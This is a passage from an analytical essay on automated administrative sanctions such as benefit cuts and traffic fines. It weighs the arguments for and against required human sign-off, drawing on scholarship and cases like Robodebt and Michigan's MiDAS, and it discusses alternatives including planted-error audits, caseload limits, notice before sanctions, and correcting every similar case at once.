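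None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so it is uncertain how much the protection, the hearing or the type of proposal affects how often officials overrule the system. In Poland, counsellors interviewed the unemployed people they classified, but many counsellors still let the computer decide, which gives some reason to doubt that a personal meeting is enough to make officials use their own judgment.

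## Arguments for and against required human sign-off, and the alternatives

Supporters defend human sign-off partly as a way to catch wrongful sanctions, though reviewers catch only some of them. They also want someone who can show mercy, notice circumstances the rule doesn't cover, and answer for the result. Critics reply that reviewers seldom do any of these three things when their office handles thousands of cases, and that authorities could protect more people by spending the money on something else.

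### Mercy and the unforeseen case

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, distinguishes rules from standards. A 50 mph speed limit is a rule because it settles the outcome in advance, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because someone has to judge afterwards what was reasonable. Software applies rules, so an agency that automates a decision chooses to govern it by rules. Citron concluded that agencies shouldn't automate decisions in which people can plead circumstances that the software can't anticipate. She also took the words "decision maker may" in a statute as an explicit sign that a person should decide.

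Citron cited Australian guidance for this last point. Fourteen years later, the Australian parliament changed "must" to "may" in its law on benefit penalties, and software then unlawfully cancelled 985 payments. Applying Citron's test to the amended section would have revealed the problem.

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues for keeping a person involved on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains why a model can't do this. A model uses only a person's recorded features, so two people with the same features always get the same result. If the only features are age and missed appointments, two claimants of the same age who each missed two appointments will be treated the same, even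 if one overslept and the other was sitting with a dying parent. The agency could add a field for bereavement, but that wouldn't help a claimant whose reason nobody had anticipated.

The argument from individual justice depends on the official finding out about the dying parent. An official who sees only the recorded features before signing has no information beyond the model's inputs. Individual justice is therefore a good reason to let people speak to an official, but a much weaker reason to require a signature.

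Binns also warns that people may apply judgment unevenly. For example, Australian job seekers who could explain themselves well had an advantage, and an authority can't easily stop its reviewers from being kinder to articulate people.

Language models complicate the claim that only a human can respond to the individual case, since they can read a letter about a dying parent even if the form has no field for it. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that the flaws of human officials don't show that machines would do better. Even if a model weighed excuses sensibly, a tribunal couldn't hold it accountable for rejecting one.

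Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that accountability is the main reason to involve a person. They describe Article 22 of the GDPR as a second-class right that has been nearly impossible to enforce, though they wrote before the SCHUFA judgment and the Uber fine. They propose treating human intervention as part of an organisation's duty to show that it complies with the law, so that intervention would no longer depend on individuals claiming a right. The organisation would use its data protection impact assessment to plan the intervention and to keep checking that it was meaningful.

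### When the signature protects the authority

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that human sign-off can make accountability worse. According to Green, people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and make flawed systems look acceptable. When a system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision.

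Reviewers sometimes recognise bad advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But they had also heard the caller's account and could compare the score with it, which an official who sees only the software's summary of a case can't do.

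Green's point about false reassurance fits the way authorities and courts treat sign-off. The British Home Office argues that its immigration tool IPIC isn't automated decision-making because staff decide whether to accept each recommendation. EU law also rewards sign-off to some extent, because an authority that adds meaningful review avoids the SCHUFA requirement to keep the risk of error low. But Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS produced debts and fraud findings with no human decision, so governments evidently adopt bad systems even without human sign-off to reassure them.

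It is less certain that front-line staff end up with the blame. Australian officials had reviewed all the unlawful cancellations, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman held their departments responsible. That finding took a long investigation, which most wrongful sanctions never get.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right has failed to achieve any of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". People might, for example, set the rules beforehand, hear challenges afterwards and supervise the system as a whole.

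### The case for leaving people out

An authority could also drop human sign-off and openly let the machine decide. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) is an early argument for using machine learning in American government. In a summary of it, Coglianese and Lehr expect greater accuracy, less human bias and more efficiency, as long as officials still engage with the public with empathy.

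Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, adds a democratic argument for automation. A legislature that relies on thousands of officials can't be sure they will all follow its instructions, since some may serve their own interests or an industry's. Software follows the objective its designers set, so the public has far fewer people to hold to account. The designers also need a precise objective, which may push the legislature to state more clearly what it wants.

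Robodebt is a difficult case for this view because it consistently applied its designers' unlawful instructions to hundreds of thousands of people. Calo and Citron (2021) object more generally in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies owe their authority to their expertise and ability to adapt, and that they give up both when they automate. They would let agencies adopt technology only where it strengthens these qualities. Australia's benefit penalties support their concern, since the department did not notice that its software no longer matched the law.

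The savings from removing human sign-off on penalties are hard to estimate. According to Coglianese, Estonia saves about 2% of its GDP a year by automating bureaucratic processes, but this figure covers digital government in general.

Openness is a good argument against required sign-off. A letter stating that software imposed a fine tells the recipient what to challenge, while an official's name at the bottom may suggest an assessment that never took place. Views differ on how much more the authority should explain. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, think it can be enough to explain an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. That would not satisfy the Court of Justice of the EU, which in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* required an explanation of how the procedure had used the customer's own data. The explanation the court required is more useful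 to someone contesting a penalty because it can reveal which fact is wrong.

#### Huq's four grounds

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general.

The first is accuracy. He argues that American law promises people a process with an acceptable rate of error rather than a correct result for each person. Machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do.

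Huq also considers the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, and finds that the law seldom protects participation for its own sake. In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he adds that having a powerful stranger air and judge one's flaws can be humiliating, and that an impersonal machine may do less harm to a person's dignity.

He also rejects the argument that the state owes everyone an individual assessment, partly because human officials generalise too. Finally, he takes seriously the worry that automation gives the state more power over its citizens, but doubts that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by asking for a human.

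Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the usual standards of its industry and respect due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, agrees that people are owed a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He expects that some people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

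Huq's reasoning works less well for sanctions than for the predictions he mostly discusses, as one of his own examples shows. A laptop displays a blue screensaver nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue and will usually be right. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have noticed if it had been another colour.

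Suppose that 90% of claimants with a certain pattern of payments turned out to have hidden income. An honest claimant with the same pattern gets the same fraud score, and would have got it whether or not she hid income. If the agency punishes people based on the score, she has no reason to stay honest. A radar reading does give drivers a reason to slow down, because a slower car produces a lower reading.

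Huq accepts that statistical evidence deters less well, but replies that deterrence is the state's concern and that governments mostly use machine learning for prediction. He also concedes that machines may be unsuitable if the main purpose is to assign blame. A sanction assigns blame, so on his own reasoning a score shouldn't be enough to justify one. An official's signature wouldn't solve this, because an official who relies on the score makes the same guess. The claimant needs the agency to find evidence of what she did, and a payroll record may provide that better than a reviewer's opinion.

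Huq also excludes decisions with an ethical element, such as whether an excuse is good enough, so he and Citron are closer than they first appear. Under both positions, a machine could penalise a missed deadline, but a person would decide whether a hospital stay excused it.

### When the penalty falls on a company

The arguments about mercy and dignity are much weaker when an authority fines a company. Coglianese gives the example of a food-processing company penalised for failing to keep perishable food cool. The official who imposes the penalty doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, only that it reports temperatures accurately, and Coglianese thinks courts can treat a validated AI system in much the same way. This is convincing for the temperature, but a thermometer can't establish whether a power cut excused the company or whether the fine should be €5,000 or €50,000.

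Small companies are often just one or two people. The $2,340 penalty against ATL & Sons fell in practice on a married couple who had misunderstood an extension. A large company has accountants and lawyers to handle official letters, and it can usually afford to pay first and argue later. It needs an official to review the decision far less than a benefit claimant does, except where the authority has wide discretion over a very large fine. The size of the business and the sum at stake are therefore a better guide to whether sign-off is needed than whether the recipient is a legal person.

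The US Constitution doesn't give the most protection to those who need it most. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, seeks civil penalties. Lawyers have since debated how far this right extends to other agencies, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. An investment firm accused of fraud can therefore insist that human jurors hear its case, while someone who loses a week's benefit has no such right.

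### Ways to improve review

#### Deciding before seeing the proposal

An authority that keeps human sign-off can hide the software's proposal until the reviewer has recorded a decision. If the two match, the authority issues the sanction. If they differ, a second official decides. The record then shows how far the reviewer moved towards the software's figure, which an ordinary log would not show.

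Ziadeh and Knoche's comparison of experiments supports this order, but deciding first probably doesn't remove the AI's influence altogether. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment made their own estimates first and still moved towards the AI's. They may have forgotten their first answers in the weeks between, so a decision recorded a minute earlier might shift less.

The main drawback is that the software saves no time, because the reviewer has to do the whole job without help. For mass penalties, an authority could realistically do this only in serious cases or for a random sample.

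#### Reasons for agreeing

Nevada has planned a system that makes it particularly easy for a human reviewer to agree with an automated draft. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that drafts rulings in disputes over unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, and is meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

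As with the Home Office's IPIC, agreeing with a draft takes less work than disagreeing, and the department learns nothing about the drafts that referees wrongly accepted. It could also investigate a random sample of agreements.

Requiring reasons for every decision would also make the effort of agreeing with the system and overriding it more equal. Citron proposed fields in which officials enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. There is indirect evidence that this would help, since people correct fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting takes extra work. But reviewers can paste the same sentence into every file, and in Skitka's experiments a reminder to verify each instruction made no measurable difference. A specific question, such as which document shows that the claimant was working in March, would be harder to answer without looking at the file.

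#### Planted errors and audits

Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. A benefits office could test its reviewers the same way by adding invented cases with known errors to their queue, as long as it removed them before any letter went out.

Planting known errors among the cases makes it possible to estimate how many wrong sanctions reviewers miss, which the override rate doesn't measure. If reviewers stop 360 sanctions in a month, all of them correctly, and catch 40 of 200 planted errors, they seem to find about 20% of errors. The real errors then probably number about 360 ÷ 0.2 = 1,800, of which 1,440 got through. With only 200 planted cases the estimate is rough, and the true number of errors could easily lie between 1,400 and 2,500. The estimate is also too low if the planted errors are easier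 to spot than the real ones. This kind of test would not have exposed the fault in the British motorway cameras, because nobody could have planted an error they didn't know about.

Audits of approved cases avoid this problem if the auditors look for evidence outside the file, for example by asking the person concerned. They also correct agencies' tendency to learn more from the offenders they miss than from the people they wrongly punish. Citron observed that officials might study and repair the American "No Fly" algorithm if a terrorist got past it, but that they probably wouldn't if it mistook a four-year-old for a terrorist. A welfare agency similarly has strong reason to study the fraud it missed, while many people whom it wrongly punished never complain.

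The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles shows that audits can find errors the original reviewers missed. But an audit protects only the people in the sample unless the authority acts on the findings.

#### Caseload limits

A limit on cases per reviewer can be calculated from how long a proper check takes. If a check takes 15 minutes, someone who reviews for seven hours a day can handle 28 cases. No study described here varied the caseload of real officials, so it is uncertain how much a limit would help.

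On the Los Angeles figures, 30,000 requests at four minutes each take 2,000 hours a year. At the 14.1 minutes that trained assistants needed, they would take 7,050 hours, which would require about three more full-time employees. The court may be ordering some 1,200 people a year to pay on claims it should have refused. The extra staff wouldn't catch every error, but the expense is small compared with the harm.

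A limit forces an office that imposes very large numbers of sanctions to hire many more people, impose fewer sanctions or admit that it can't review them all.

### Protection without sign-off

#### Proof before the first letter

An authority can test software without acting on its results by running it alongside officials who decide the same cases independently. The authority then investigates the cases where the software and the officials disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Such a test would have revealed the problem quickly in Michigan, where 85% of the fraud findings made by software alone were wrong. In a random sample of 100 findings, investigators would have expected to find about 85 errors.

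*Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) recommended that Australia require an assurance process, with independent review and approval, before an agency adopts such a system. An agency that wanted to use AI would have to show that the system followed the underlying legislation, both before deployment and over time. The ongoing requirement matters because a system can become unlawful without any change to its code, as Australia's benefit software did.

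Testing cannot determine how many errors are acceptable. With 7.9 million traffic fines a year, a system that is right 99% of the time would still issue 79,000 wrongful ones, and the people who receive them would need a remedy.

#### Notice and suspension

The cheapest remedy is to send people a letter before the sanction takes effect, which should state the facts, where they came from and how to object. Citron described American benefit systems that ended payments without warning, and others whose letters gave hardly any reasons, often because the software kept no record of them. She proposed that every system keep an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind each step and who entered the information. Once an agency has an audit trail, it can produce an informative letter at very little cost.

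Notice fails if the authority treats silence as a confession, as Michigan did with its fraud questionnaire.

If a sanction is suspended during a challenge, the government goes without the money while the facts are uncertain; otherwise, the person sanctioned does. Waiting eight weeks for €300 barely inconveniences a government, but a person on benefits who goes without it may fall behind with the rent. American courts have long recognised this difference. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), agencies have had to offer a hearing before they end some welfare benefits.

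In the Netherlands, an appeal against a traffic fine suspends the duty to pay, yet only about 6% of recipients appeal. This suggests that authorities exaggerate the risk of people appealing merely to delay payment. The case for enforcing a sanction immediately is stronger when it prevents danger, such as by taking a drunk driver off the road.

#### Who appeals

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to general oversight of the systems. The available figures show both the value and the limits of such a right.

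| People who could object or claim | Share who did | Share of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients of Dutch traffic fines, 2023 | just over 6% | about 33% |
| Drivers cited by the Athens cameras, spring 2026 | 17% | 12% |
| Australians asked for more information to support compensation | 15% | 69% |

The success rates of appeals don't show how many sanctions were wrong overall. A third of appeals against the Dutch fines succeeded, but uncontested fines were probably wrong less often, since many drivers know that they were speeding. Appeals annulled 2% of all the fines, and the share that were wrong could be higher, because some people pay a wrongful fine to be rid of it.

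Dutch scan cars show how much a low appeal rate could matter. Suppose the cars produce four million parking fines a year and 10%, or 400,000, are wrongful. If drivers contested these fines as rarely as traffic fines, they would file 240,000 objections. Even if half succeeded, drivers would still pay 280,000 fines they didn't owe.

Review on request can nevertheless protect more people than universal sign-off for the same money. The invented benefits office had 1,200 hours a month, enough to spend 72 seconds on each of 60,000 cases. If 6% of recipients objected, the same hours would allow 20 minutes for each objection. The 72-second review stopped 20% of the wrongful sanctions, so review on request would stop more if over a fifth of the wrongly sanctioned people objected and officials decided their cases correctly. The official would also hear from the person, which the argument from individual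 justice requires.

Some people will object far more readily than others. Someone with a lawyer in the family will write a better letter than someone who is ill or can't read the notice. Objecting should therefore take only a phone call or a tick on a form, and an authority would do well to contact people it knows to be vulnerable. The official who reviews the objection can also be subject to automation bias. Citron recommended training hearing officers about this bias, and such training helped somewhat in Skitka's second experiment.

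#### Correcting every similar case

A successful appeal usually helps one person. If a faulty rule caused the error, the authority can search its records for everyone affected by that rule and cancel their sanctions without waiting for them to ask. Under Australia's compensation scheme, the department had recommended payment for 651 people by December 2025. It identified 614 of them from its own records, and only 37 qualified by answering its invitation.

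Citron also argued that when courts weigh the cost of a procedure, they should count the benefit of correcting many cases. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), an American court deciding whether someone is entitled to an extra procedure weighs that person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the expense to the government. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine a program that wrongly took $500 from a claimant. The expense seems unreasonable if the court considers only that claimant, but if the same fault would affect 2,000 more people, finding it and repairing the software once would save them $1 million.

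Correcting every decision at once can let guilty people escape penalties. When the British police dropped cases from the faulty motorway cameras, most of the drivers had probably been speeding. This is acceptable for small fines. For large fraud penalties, it may be right for the authority to examine each file, provided it does the work itself and suspends collection in the meantime.

#### Errors found after the deadline

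Short appeal periods make sense because witnesses forget and authorities need to know how much money they can count on. The recipient usually knows at once whether someone else was driving, so two or four weeks may be enough to report it, provided the letter arrives and the recipient is well enough to read it.

The same deadline makes no sense for an error that the recipient can't see. A driver whom motorway cameras wrongly recorded in 2021 could not realistically have discovered the delay between the camera and the sign, which National Highways identified as a national problem only in October 2025. Under a strict deadline, that driver would have been left with a penalty caused by a fault in the state's equipment. The imbalance is worse when the authority gives itself more time. Under Robodebt, people had to find payslips that could be years old because the agency had reopened their old payments.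 Austria's new law allows two weeks for an objection and lets the authority recall faulty decisions for two months. Both periods would be far too short for a fault like the British one.

Sacher and Santow propose that people should not be held responsible for errors materially caused by an automated system, including errors in how an official used it, and that agencies should have to notify everyone affected. The ordinary deadline could then still apply to excuses and other facts that the recipient knows. For a system error, the deadline would run only from when the authority told the recipient about the error, and the authority would refund clear cases without an application.

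Opponents can fairly say that this leaves old decisions open for years. It might also discourage an authority from looking for faults, since each one it found would cost it money. But a strict deadline discourages this search too, because an authority that keeps the money after a few weeks gains nothing by finding its mistakes. Under either rule, someone outside the authority should have the power to audit its approved sanctions.
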